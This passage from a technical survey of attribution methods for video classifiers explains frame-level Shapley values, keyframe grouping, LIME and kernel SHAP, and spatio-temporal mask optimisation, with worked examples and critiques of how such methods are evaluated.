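- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the score of the full clip minus the score of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two frames that have the same effect on every selection get the same score.
- **Monotonicity:** if a frame adds at least as much to class A as to class B in every selection, its score for A is at least as high as its score for B.

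Leave-one-out meets the last two conditions and fails only efficiency, so the choice between the methods depends on whether the scores need to add up. They do if someone wants to say that a moment accounts for a given share of an alarm score, but not if someone only wants to rank frames. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which conditions one prefers. The conditions also constrain only how the scores are calculated from $v$, so if the fill-in makes $v$ misleading, the Shapley values will be misleading too.

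When all the frames are removed, freezing has no frame left to copy, so the analyst has to choose the empty clip's score, $v(\emptyset)$. This score enters every frame's Shapley value with weight $-1/n$. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.1, each Shapley value in the example would fall by 0.1, and frame 2's would go from 0.067 to −0.033. The ranking would stay the same, but frame 2 would appear to count against the label.

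### When a frame has a near-copy

Suppose the camera records the hand holding the plate in two identical frames, 1a and 1b, and the model's score is the same with one copy as with both. Removing either copy leaves the score at 0.9, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, while frame 3 still gets 0.6. Freezing always produces these zeros, because it fills the gap left by one copy with the other.

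Real video contains many nearly identical frames, which can hide the evidence that a model depends on. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) studied networks that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound video of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. It is defined by only two moments, when the ventricle is fullest and when it is emptiest, and experts had traced the ventricle in those two frames. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the scan and, as a control, replaced an equal area elsewhere.

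Replacing the ventricle in the two traced frames out of 32 moved one network's estimate no more than replacing a control area did (0.0173 against 0.0182, on a scale from 0 to 1). Replacing it in all 32 frames moved the estimate twice as much as replacing the control area. In a further test, the area highlighted by an attribution map was replaced. For 95% of patients, neither this replacement nor that of the ventricle moved the estimate when only two frames were changed, but this share fell to 62% when all frames were changed. An auditor who tested only the two frames that define the measurement would have concluded that the network ignored the ventricle. The control makes the 32-frame result good evidence against that conclusion, because a larger disturbance alone would have moved the estimate in both cases.

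*Feature Importance* (2023) argues that zero is the correct value for a feature perfectly correlated with another, because dropping it loses no accuracy. That is true of each copy separately, but an auditor who discards both frames because each scored zero loses 0.6.

Removing frames in pairs exposes the problem. If the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, the frames can stand in for each other, as with the two copies, where the joint drop is 0.6 and the separate drops sum to 0. If the joint drop is smaller, the frames depend on each other, as with frames 1 and 3 of the original clip, where the joint drop is 0.8 and the separate drops sum to 1.2.

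### Play Fair

In 2020, Price and Damen applied Shapley values to video frames and called the result the Element Shapley Value. Their multi-scale model does not need substitutes for removed frames. They mainly study a temporal relational network (TRN), which extracts features from each frame and then relates the frames to one another, and they test it on Something-Something V2.

For eight frames, they compute the values exactly. For longer clips, they rewrite the formula as an average over sizes:

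$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \Big( \operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=s,\; i \in S} v(S) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=s-1,\; i \notin S} v(S) \Big)$$

In the plate example, frame 1 gets $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ at size one, $0.55 - 0.15 = 0.4$ at size two and $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ at size three. The average is again 0.367. In this form, each run of the model can be used to score every frame, since each selection either contains a given frame or doesn't.

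The sampling algorithm starts with all the single frames, lists every way of adding one more frame to them, and keeps a random sample of the results up to a set limit. It then extends those in the same way until it reaches the full clip. For each frame and selection size, it records the average score of selections with the frame and of those without it. Building large selections from small ones lets the algorithm reuse the small ones' scores, because the multi-scale model computes a long selection partly from the shorter ones inside it. On 16-frame clips, the estimates correlated at 0.99 with the exact values after the algorithm had scored fewer than a fifth of the possible selections. That test excluded clips with very low class scores, whose values are too small to be informative.

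Price and Damen call a frame supporting if its Shapley value is above zero and distracting otherwise. Subtracting a frame's value for the predicted class from its value for the true class gives its value for the difference between the two scores, so contrastive explanations require no further runs of the model. In one clip, a battery rolls along a surface and the model wrongly predicts "pulling something from left to right". The early frames favour the wrong answer, and the frames in which the battery is rolling favour the right one.

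Their best-known result comes from dropping frames. They ranked the eight frames of each validation clip and removed the lowest-ranked first. On average, the class score rose until they had removed four frames, and accuracy was still at its original level when only two remained. Removing four frames this way raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% when they ranked frames with Grad-CAM and 7% with integrated gradients, two methods that use the model's gradients.

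The experiment supports the conclusion that many clips contain a small set of frames from which this model can recognise the action, and that other frames in the same clip make it less likely to do so. It does not show that the network could run on two frames, because Price and Damen scored the frames for the true class, which they acknowledge as privileged knowledge and which nobody knows when a model is in use. Dropping the frames that count against the right answer will naturally help the model reach it. The rise in accuracy also means that the model got some clips right that it had previously got wrong, and these gains can offset losses on other clips. An audit of a deployed model should score frames for the class the model predicted.

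Other patterns suggest that frames are often redundant. A frame adds less, on average, when more frames are already present, so short selections capture most of the evidence. As Price and Damen fed more frames to the model, the share of supporting frames fell. When they swapped a frame for one a few places away, its value changed little, though more distant swaps changed it more.

The position of the most important frames varied by class. Frames from the middle of a clip had the highest values overall, but for "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, which rule out a similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again.

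### Grouping frames before scoring them

Shapley values avoid the double zero that leave-one-out gives to copies, but they divide the credit. In the four-frame version of the plate clip, whichever copy joins first gets all the credit and the second gets nothing:

| Frame | Original clip | With frame 1 duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.142 for each copy |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.442 |

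Frames 1 and 3 were equally important before frame 1 was duplicated. Now frame 3 appears about three times as important as either copy of frame 1, although the model and the event are the same. The two copies' scores add up to only 0.283, so summing them doesn't restore the balance. Frame 3's score rises because at least one of two copies is more likely to be added before it than a single frame would be, and frame 3 then completes the pair. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same effect for variables in a dataset, where duplicating a variable lowers its Shapley value and changes the values of the others.

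*MinShap* (2026) describes a trade-off between Shapley values, which are stable but can be positive for redundant features, and leave-one-out-style measures, which detect redundancy but can be unstable. In video, Shapley values divide the credit for a long static shot among all its frames, so the single frame showing a brief event can outrank every frame of a longer event that mattered as much.

Wijayasingha responds in *MoCKEFA* by merging redundant frames before scoring anything. The model itself decides what counts as redundant. The method tracks a margin, defined as the model's highest class score minus the average of the next three, and proceeds as follows:

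1. Take the first two frames. Replace both with the first, then both with the second, and keep whichever version lowers the margin less. That frame is the provisional keyframe.
2. Add the next frame to the group. Compare the provisional keyframe with the newcomer as a stand-in for the whole group, and again keep the better one.
3. Continue until the relative drop in the margin exceeds a threshold. Close the group before the frame that caused this.
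4. Start the next group at that frame, using the original clip again rather than one in which the earlier groups are already merged.

In one 16-frame clip, this produced five keyframes. The first represented frames 0 to 4, frames 5, 6 and 7 each represented only themselves, and frame 14 represented frames 8 to 15. The Shapley formula then treats each keyframe group as a single player, so merging a pair of copies would restore the pair's 0.367.

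Every group starts from the original clip, so earlier merges don't influence later ones, but nothing controls the combined effect of all the merges, which Wijayasingha can only measure afterwards. The tests used 3,783 UCF101 clips, 1,044 Something-Something V2 clips, and the same two networks as the comparison of fill-ins. The removal AUC is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as the keyframes are removed, highest-scoring first. A better ranking makes the probability fall sooner, which makes the area smaller.

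| Result | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyframes per clip | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Predictions unchanged after merging | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Removal AUC, Shapley values for groups | 0.646 | 0.340 |
| Removal AUC, Shapley values for frames | 0.663 | 0.380 |
| Removal AUC, random order | 0.688 | 0.460 |
| Removal AUC, last keyframe first | 0.697 | 0.402 |

Merging frames rarely changes the model's label on UCF101, but it changes the label for almost one in ten clips on Something-Something. For those clips, the attribution explains a prediction that the model didn't make on the original video. A stricter threshold raised the agreement between original and merged labels to 96.7%, but left 11.9 keyframes per clip, which is too many for a good summary.

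Groups beat single frames on both datasets, but on Something-Something, Shapley values for single frames already achieve two thirds of the groups' improvement over random order. Removing keyframes from last to first, without any attribution, achieves about half. Late frames often show how a manipulation turned out, so a method could do fairly well on this dataset by preferring them.

The test also favours the method it evaluates. It removes whole groups from the merged clips, and Wijayasingha averages the frame scores within each group to make them comparable. Averaging scores redundant frames too low. In the plate clip, it would give the pair of copies 0.142, although their joint contribution is 0.367. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of original frames from the original clips.

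Wijayasingha also acknowledges that a single fixed threshold doesn't suit every clip and that very similar neighbours sometimes end up in different groups. The grouping itself takes a lot of computation, which offsets part of the saving from having fewer players.

*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* casts further doubt on Shapley values for single frames. It tests them with insertion AUC, the area under the curve as frames are added back to the clip, highest-ranked first. Higher scores are better. With V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something, ranking frames by sampled estimates of their Shapley values scored 0.573, compared with 0.572 for a random order. The other three combinations of model and dataset gave much the same result.

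This conflicts with the clear advantage over random order in *MoCKEFA*, perhaps because the studies approximated the values differently. *MoCKEFA* computed its frame values along a tree that joins neighbouring frames first, so it partly grouped them even when scoring them one by one. Plain sampling treats every frame as a separate player, which can divide the credit into shares so small that noise hides them when there are too few samples.

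*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* looks for sets of frames that are enough by themselves to support the model's decision, instead of dividing credit among frames. The search removes one frame at a time, always the one whose removal leaves the model most confident, until none remain, then restores frames in reverse order until the probability is within 10% of the original. It then sets those frames aside and searches the rest of the clip for another set.

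For one convolutional network on UCF101, the sets averaged 1.1 of 16 frames, so one frame was usually enough. TimeSformer needed an average of 2.8 of its 8 frames on Something-Something. This search reached an insertion AUC of 0.783 in the V-JEPA 2 test, but it ranks frames by keeping the same probability high under the same fill-in, which is close to what the test measures.

Sets of frames can also show what a model missed. V-JEPA 2 labelled a clip of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack as "stuffing something into something". The frames that sufficed for this answer came mostly from early in the clip. A search for frames that favoured the true class found a set that included the person taking the object back out. Keeping only that set raised the true class's score from 0.09 to 0.91. Like Play Fair, the search needs the true label, so it diagnoses an error after the fact.

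### LIME and kernel SHAP

Two widely used methods estimate all the scores together by fitting a line. LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes random combinations of parts and records the target score each time. It then fits a linear model in which $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_M z_M$$

Each frame's coefficient is its attribution score. If we fit the coefficients to all eight selections of the plate clip, weighted equally, the frames get 0.375, 0.075 and 0.375. The ranking matches that of the Shapley values, but the scores sum to 0.825 instead of 0.8.

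Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a particular weighting of the selections turns this fit into an exact calculation of Shapley values. Their method, kernel SHAP, gives a selection that keeps $k$ of $M$ parts the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The full clip and the empty clip get infinite weight, so the fitted line must match the model exactly at both ends, and the scores therefore sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two clips. With three frames, the other six selections each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns scores of 0.367, 0.067 and 0.367. LIME's usual weights are chosen by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee show that they don't generally produce Shapley values.

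With many parts, the weighting favours selections that keep very few parts or nearly all of them. For 200 parts, the selections that keep exactly one have a combined weight about 50 times that of the selections that keep exactly 100. The same is true of the selections that remove exactly one. For video, half of this emphasis falls on clips with nearly everything missing, which least resemble the training data.

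Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted both methods to video in their REVEX framework, along with several others, and compared them on 90 clips from three datasets. They divided most clips into about 200 regions of similar colour that extend over space and time, and used blur as the fill-in. In their comparison, deletion AUC is the area under the score curve as the highest-ranked evidence disappears. These are the averages over their three networks:

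| Method | How it removes regions | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About half at random | 0.171 | 0.781 |
| RISE | About half at random | 0.208 | 0.720 |
| Kernel SHAP | From a few to nearly all | 0.225 | 0.716 |
| Leave-one-out | One at a time | 0.294 | 0.670 |
| Keep one | All but one | 0.445 | 0.528 |

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) uses a regular grid instead of colour regions, and gives each grid cell the average score of the clips in which that cell was kept.

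Kernel SHAP ranked below LIME despite its stronger theoretical basis. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that its many heavily blurred clips gave noisy scores, and the poor result for keeping only a single region supports this. With roughly 1,000 samples for 200 regions, kernel SHAP's estimates are also far from the exact Shapley values. Leave-one-out did worse than all three random-sampling methods, but it used about 200 forward passes to their 1,000, which may explain part of the gap. It also can't detect regions that can substitute for each other. The tests removed evidence with the same blur as the explanations, so the ranking may not hold when frames are frozen instead.

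Regions of this kind are suited to finding what in the picture mattered, but to find when, it is better to give LIME or kernel SHAP a handful of time segments. Eight segments have only 256 possible selections, so an analyst can run them all and eliminate sampling error.

### Choosing the unit of time

The best evidence on how to divide a recording into segments comes from sensor data rather than video. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing recordings of, for example, hand movements, eye movements and the brightness of stars. The number of segments mattered more than the method of division, and equal segments usually did as well as or better than segments that an algorithm had fitted to the data. The exceptions were mostly cases where the fitted segments had very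 uneven lengths.

The result is only a starting point for video, where a division that accounts for cuts and bursts of action may work better. Equal segments have another advantage with freezing, because differences in length can't make some jumps larger than others.

Papadeas and colleagues also found that when segments differ in length, dividing each segment's score by its number of time points improves the ranking of individual moments. The undivided score is still the right one for comparing whole events.

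A workable procedure for a clip is:

1. Decide how precise the answer has to be. If the question is whether the model reacted to the hand letting go of the plate, a segment that also contains the approach is too long. The model's own sampling sets the lower limit. A model that receives eight frames from a ten-second video has one frame every 1.25 seconds, and no attribution can be more precise than that. If the model splits a long video into short clips and averages their scores, use those clips as the units, because the average can leave one out without any fill-in.
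2. Divide the video into about eight equal segments. Record the leave-one-out score of each one and the target score when it is the only segment left.
3. Look for segments that score well alone but have a leave-one-out score near zero. Something else in the video probably replaces them. Remove them in pairs to find out what.
4. If the replacement is next door, merge the two segments. If it is elsewhere, as when the plate goes down twice, report the two as alternatives. Grouping methods that merge only neighbours will miss this case.
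5. Compute Shapley values for the resulting units. Use keyframe groups instead if the action is very uneven in pace, but first check that the merged clip still gets the same label.
6. Shift all the boundaries by half a segment and repeat. A peak that stays at the same moment is more credible than one that moves with the boundary.
7. Split the highest-scoring unit in two and score the halves. Stop when the difference between them is no larger than the change caused by shifting the boundaries or switching to a second fill-in.

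## Finding the regions in space and time that matter

Splitting a clip into shorter segments narrows down when the evidence appears, but doesn't show where in the picture it is. Scoring places as well as moments creates many more parts. Eight frames, each divided into a 14-by-14 grid, make 1,568 parts, and an analyst can test only a tiny fraction of their combinations. Mask optimisation instead gives every part a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the model's gradients to adjust all the weights together.

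### How to optimise a mask

During the search, the model's own weights stay fixed and only the mask changes. In the version that keeps evidence, a mask value of 1 shows the original pixel, 0 shows a blurred copy, and values in between mix the two:

$$\tilde{x}_t = M_t \odot x_t + (1 - M_t) \odot \text{blur}(x_t)$$

The search looks for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{t,i,j} M_{t,i,j} \;-\; s(\tilde{x})$$

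where $i$ and $j$ give a pixel's position in frame $t$. The sum charges for every pixel kept, and the other term rewards a high target score. Each step runs the model on the masked clip, uses a backward pass to find how a small change in each mask value would affect the result, and shifts all the values slightly in the better direction. A search usually takes a few hundred steps.

A mask can also delete evidence, and the search is then for the smallest removal that lowers the score. The two versions can give different answers. In the three-frame plate clip, the model needed both the frame with the plate above the table and the frame with the plate on it. A mask that keeps evidence must retain both frames, but a mask that deletes evidence only has to remove one. If the plate goes down twice and either descent is enough, a keeping mask can retain just one descent, while a deleting mask has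 to remove both. An auditor who suspects that a clip contains repeated evidence should therefore run both versions.

Both versions need further constraints. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* that the search closely resembles the search for adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead a network. A search that can choose any pixels may find scattered specks that raise the score without showing anything the model normally uses. Most methods therefore limit the mask's area and require it to be smooth.

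### A mask over time alone

Mänttäri and colleagues optimised a deleting mask with one value per frame, where 1 means that the frame repeats the one before it. They minimised

$$\lambda_1 \sum_t m_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_{t+1} - m_t|^{\beta} \;+\; s(\tilde{x})$$

The first term penalises long masks, and the second penalises changes between neighbouring frames. The experiments on Something-Something V2 use $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.02$. With these values, freezing one block of four frames in the middle of a clip adds a penalty of 0.08 (0.04 for its length and 0.04 for its two edges), while freezing four separate frames adds 0.20. The separate frames are worth choosing only if freezing them lowers the score by at least 0.12 more than freezing the block does.

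The search runs for 300 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, regardless of the clip's length. Unlike a search for the single best excerpt, it can find several separate stretches. But the mask starts in the middle of the clip, and at the reported learning rate of 0.001, Adam can move each underlying value by only about 0.3 in 300 steps. The starting position may affect where the mask ends up, so it helps to try several.

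They compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM on 1,575 Something-Something clips from eleven classes on which the two networks performed similarly. The masks averaged 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM. On KTH, they averaged 10.6 of 32 frames for I3D and 15.2 for the LSTM. In a clip of two objects moving past each other, I3D's mask covered only the frames in which they first pass, and freezing those frames cut I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.002.

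Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that I3D compresses time into a few high-level features, so a short disturbance can destroy one of them, whereas the recurrent network passes hidden states from the whole sequence to its prediction layer. The length penalty often kept the mask too short to fully lower the recurrent network's score. A mask that did so would have been even longer, which strengthens the finding. But freezing adds a jump, which I3D's filters may react to more strongly than the recurrent network does. The experiment also covers only one network of each kind, and I3D had about nine times as many parameters.

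### Masks that follow the evidence through a clip

Li and colleagues extended masks to pixels with STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation), which builds on extremal perturbation, a method for still images. That method fixes the share of pixels to keep, finds the best mask of that size, and then looks for the smallest share that still supports the prediction. This avoids a penalty on the mask's area that would have to be balanced against the score.

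STEP enforces the share by sorting the mask's values from highest to lowest and comparing them with a list of ones followed by zeros. Suppose a mask over five pixels has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the target share is 40%. The comparison list is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the squared differences add up to a penalty of $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15$. Lowering this penalty pushes two values towards 1 and the others towards 0, but the search can still select any two pixels.

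The image method smooths each frame's mask separately. On video, Li and colleagues found that this gave some frames too much of the area and others almost none, which broke up evidence that lasted across frames. They reasoned that the kept region should form a tube that changes gradually, and that a tube of any shape can be built from small ellipsoids. STEP therefore averages the mask over an ellipsoid that spans space and time, then applies the same sorted comparison to the result. High values that are close together in neighbouring frames stay high after averaging, while isolated ones drop and incur a penalty.

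They tested the smoothness term with insertion AUC, adding square patches back to the clip. For R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network, an eight-frame ellipsoid raised the score from 0.761 to 0.805 on 24 classes of UCF101 and from 0.448 to 0.520 on a set of EPIC-Kitchens objects. A 14-frame ellipsoid scored lower than the eight-frame one on both datasets with this network. For a recurrent network, the scores changed by less than 0.01. The term is based on the assumption that evidence lasts, so it may stretch or miss an event that occupies a single frame.

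STEP's advantage also disappeared on the dataset that depends most on motion. For R(2+1)D on Something-Something, STEP scored 0.39, while Grad-CAM scored 0.54 and XRAI scored 0.50. Grad-CAM's maps were eight times coarser in time, and XRAI pools gradient scores within regions of similar pixels. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may depend on continuous regions rather than separate regions in particular frames. The test may also favour the coarser methods, because adding large connected regions gives the model a more natural input than adding small ones.

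A mask that keeps only a small part of a video can show what a model relies on. In some UCF101 clips, 5% of the pixels were enough for a high score, and those pixels showed a background object, such as the backboard in a basketball clip, rather than the person.

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, attribute the noise in such masks to the gradients that update them. Networks use fine texture as well as large shapes, so these gradients contain fine patterns that look random to people. Their method, F-EP, filters the gradients before each update. It uses a discrete cosine transform to express them as a sum of waves across height, width and time. It keeps the lowest-frequency waves and sometimes a small share of the highest-frequency ones, discards the rest, and transforms the result back. Because the transform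 is linear, filtering every update has the same effect as filtering the mask.

The classifier labelled one clip of floor gymnastics correctly with a probability of 0.63. With the region kept by F-EP, that probability rose to 0.76. With the regions kept by extremal perturbation and STEP, the classifier labelled the clip "balance beam", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.87. F-EP's regions also had the best overlap with hand-drawn boxes around the people and objects, a measure that Lin and colleagues introduced.

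This kind of overlap score is higher when a mask matches what a person would point to, even if the model used something else. On UCF101 with TSM, a network that shifts features between neighbouring frames, F-EP had the best overlap but came second on both measures of whether its region preserved the prediction. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset, where the classifier can often identify the action from the scene without using the person. They acknowledge that consistency and faithfulness can conflict. F-EP also marks a region in every frame, even when the object has left the picture, so its masks don't reliably show when the evidence appeared.

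### Following a moving object

Removing one region at a time needs no search, but it requires regions that follow their objects. The ball crosses the picture at 10 pixels per frame, so a fixed box between positions 25 and 45 hides it only in frames 4 and 5 and covers background in the other six. No fixed box of that size hides the ball throughout the clip, so every box may produce only a small drop in the model's score even if the model depends entirely on the ball.

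Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, make the box move. Their method works as follows:

1. Place points on a regular grid in the first frame. On UCF101 they were 8 pixels apart, which gave 196 points.
2. Move each point from frame to frame according to optical flow, an estimate of how every pixel moves. Stop tracking a point when it leaves the picture.
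3. Hide a small square around the point in each frame, which produces a tube.
4. Compare the points' paths and merge each tube with the three whose movements are most similar, so that one removal can hide more of the same object.
5. Run the model once with each merged tube hidden and record the score.

With a 3D convolutional network on UCF101, this raised the difference between insertion and deletion AUC from 0.424 for fixed boxes to 0.489. Single tubes reached 0.482, so most of the gain came before merging. But the fixed boxes lasted only half the clip, while a tube could last for all of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the motion. On Kinetics-700, the gain was smaller, from 0.261 to 0.282.

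A faster version replaces the separate runs with one forward and one backward pass. For each tube, it multiplies the gradient at every pixel by how much hiding the pixel would change its value, then adds up the products that indicate a drop in the score. This assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the pixels are gradually hidden. In the UCF101 test, this version scored 0.428, barely better than fixed boxes.

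Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that when all regions start in the first frame, someone who walks in later has no region of their own. In their example, a region that begins as background grows to cover a person who enters on the left. Cuts and camera movement cause similar problems. A tube that spans the whole clip also loses timing, which an analyst can recover by hiding each important tube during one time segment at a time. If hiding the ball affects the model's decision only in the segment where it hits something, the analyst has found both the region and the moment that matter.

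### Supervoxels and tracked objects

Supervoxels, like the colour regions that Gaya-Morey and colleagues used with LIME, don't depend on the first frame, because new ones can begin wherever the picture changes. The common SLIC algorithm forms them by clustering pixels according to colour, position and frame number. But SLIC doesn't recognise objects, so it may split a person into several pieces or join a sleeve to a wall of the same colour.

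In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and Kato use supervoxels to explain a whole class rather than a single clip. They divide each training video three times, into 15, 50 and 80 supervoxels, remove near-duplicates, and use the network's features to cluster the rest into 25 concepts, such as "hand" or "sausages" for a cooking class. A concept's score is the share of videos in which moving the network's features towards that concept raises the class score.

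The scores varied widely, from 0.94 to 0.25 in the class "bending back", but the ranking had little effect in their test. When they added concepts to a blank video one at a time, the five highest-ranked concepts let the network C3D recognise 58.5% of the clips. Five random concepts gave 55.8%, and the five lowest-ranked gave 52.3%. The gap between the highest-ranked and random concepts is 13 of the 480 test clips. When they added only one concept, the lowest-ranked concept did slightly better than the highest-ranked one.

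In *Here comes the SAM*, Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb ran LIME on regions that correspond to objects. They produced these regions with Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2), a neural network that outlines objects and tracks them through a video, and compared them with SLIC supervoxels on 30 Kinetics-400 clips that all three of their classifiers had labelled correctly.

| Measure and units | TANet | TPN | TimeSformer |
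|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion AUC, tracked objects (SAM 2) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Insertion AUC, supervoxels (SLIC) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Deletion AUC, tracked objects (SAM 2) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Deletion AUC, supervoxels (SLIC) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Tracked objects did no better on insertion and worse on deletion for every classifier. Paiva and colleagues still conclude that their explanations are more faithful, arguing that the measures favour small pieces over whole objects. In a clip of tap dancing, SLIC selected the dancer's shoes and SAM 2 selected the whole dancer. They consider the whole dancer the better explanation because the dance involves the full body, but this doesn't show that the classifier used the full body. If the shoes alone were enough for its decision, a unit as large as the dancer would hide this.

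Tracked objects are still useful when the question is about an object, such as whether the model used the person or the room. They are also easier to describe in an audit report. A sensible approach is to score whole objects first and then divide the most important one into supervoxels. But SAM 2 often took several hours to segment a 300-frame video, and its regions broke up when the camera moved quickly or the scene changed abruptly.

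### One mask for where and another for when

A high value in a single mask over pixels and frames can mean that the place matters or that the moment does, and a reader can't tell which. Vasu and colleagues therefore optimise two masks together. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value for every pixel in every frame, and the motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame.

The method blurs the pixels that the appearance mask leaves out, then replaces each frame that the motion mask leaves out with the nearest kept frame from the blurred clip. A small change in a mask value usually doesn't change which frame is copied, so this step provides no useful gradient to guide the search. The method therefore copies a single frame when it runs the model, but calculates gradients as if it had blended the candidate frames. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, avoids the ghost images that blending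 would create while still letting the search improve the mask.

For classifiers with separate verb and noun outputs, the search minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{noun}} - \log p_{\text{verb}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{area}}^{a} + \lambda_M L_{\text{area}}^{m} + \lambda_S L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_D L_{\text{sep}}$$

The probabilities are those of the originally predicted noun and verb, and the smoothness term comes from STEP. The area terms match STEP's except that they penalise only values above the target. In the five-pixel example, the values 0.3 and 0.1 still add a penalty of $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10$, but 0.9 and 0.8 are not penalised for falling short. A mask that keeps a single pixel at full strength would incur a penalty of 1 under STEP for using less than its allowance, but none here. The mask can therefore shrink when the model needs little evidence.

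The separation term stops the appearance mask from marking frames that the model never sees:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{THW} \sum_{t,i,j} M_{a,t,i,j}\,(1 - M_{m,t})$$

$H$ and $W$ are the frame's height and width. Once a copy has replaced a frame, highlights on the original have no effect on the output, so without this term the highlights could appear anywhere. When Vasu and colleagues added components to STEP one by one on EGTEA Gaze+, this term made the largest difference, reducing appearance deletion AUC from 0.52 to 0.21.

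Something-Something classes don't divide into verbs and nouns. For these, the method uses the single class score and adds flow alignment, which rewards a motion mask whose values rise and fall with the amount of movement in each frame:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = 1 - \cos(M_m, \bar{\phi})$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ lists the strength of the optical flow in each frame.

The main comparison used 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens. Since extremal perturbation and STEP have no separate mask for time, Vasu and colleagues extended both with one. These are the results for the TSM classifier:

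| Measure | Factored masks | Extremal perturbation, extended | STEP, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Appearance deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Motion insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Pixels kept | 10.3% | 50% | 70.2% |
| Frames kept | 24.5% | 61.5% | 89.8% |
| Predictions preserved by the motion mask | 98% | 33% | 65% |
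| Predictions changed by its complement | 62% | 20% | 21% |

The last two rows give the strongest support for the method. Keeping about a quarter of the frames preserved nearly every prediction, and keeping only the other frames changed most predictions. The method didn't score highest on insertion AUC, which tends to favour larger masks.

The difference in mask size is less informative because it depends partly on the settings. Li and colleagues ran STEP with 5% to 20% of the pixels, far less than the 70.2% it kept here. The deletion test also removes frames by the same copying rule that the factored method uses in its search, which probably gives that method an advantage.

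### An audit, and how far to trust it

Vasu and colleagues show how an auditor could use the masks to look for shortcuts. They grouped 200 EGTEA clips by predicted verb and looked for verbs where the masks kept few frames and the model's confidence was high.

| Average per verb | "Wash" | "Cut" | "Move around" | "Close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames kept, of 8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Confidence in the verb | 90% | 85% | 78% | 88% |
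| Number of clips | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The figures for "wash", the possible shortcut described earlier, come from only five clips. The mask kept an average of 0.8 frames per clip, so it kept none in at least one. When no frame is kept, the published formula makes each frame copy the one with the best combination of closeness and mask value. If one frame's mask value is far above the rest, nearly all the others copy it and the clip freezes. If the values are similar, each frame copies a neighbour, and much of the washing movement could survive. Freezing the clip on one chosen frame avoids this ambiguity. An auditor could also keep the sink and hands but change the movement, to see whether the model's answer changes.

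The motion and appearance masks are less separate than their names suggest. In the median clip, the noun score influenced the motion mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb score did, and the verb score influenced the appearance mask 0.85 times as strongly as the noun score did. In a test on 50 clips, replacing the two separate objectives with a single blended one worsened motion deletion AUC only from 0.234 to 0.285. Keeping a frame also keeps its objects and background, so the motion mask may select a frame for what it shows rather than for how anything moves, and "frames the model needed" would be a more accurate label.

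Flow alignment has a larger effect on the result. On 50 Something-Something clips, the correlation between the motion mask and the amount of movement was 0.37 with the flow-alignment term and −0.21 without it. Without the term, the mask tended slightly toward still frames. An auditor who sees moving frames highlighted can't tell how much of that is due to the classifier and how much to the term, and should run the search with and without it.

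The method's results on Something-Something are also much weaker. With TSM, the selected frames alone preserved only 13% of predictions, although the motion deletion AUC was an excellent 0.11. A deletion curve covers little area if it starts low, so a mask that has already lost the evidence can score well. When Vasu and colleagues made the separation term very weak, the mask collapsed, and motion deletion AUC fell to 0.026 while motion insertion AUC was only 0.042. Strengthening the term prevents the collapse, probably because keeping more frames is another way to reduce the penalty. Before interpreting a mask, an analyst should therefore run the model on the kept evidence alone and reject the mask if the label changes.

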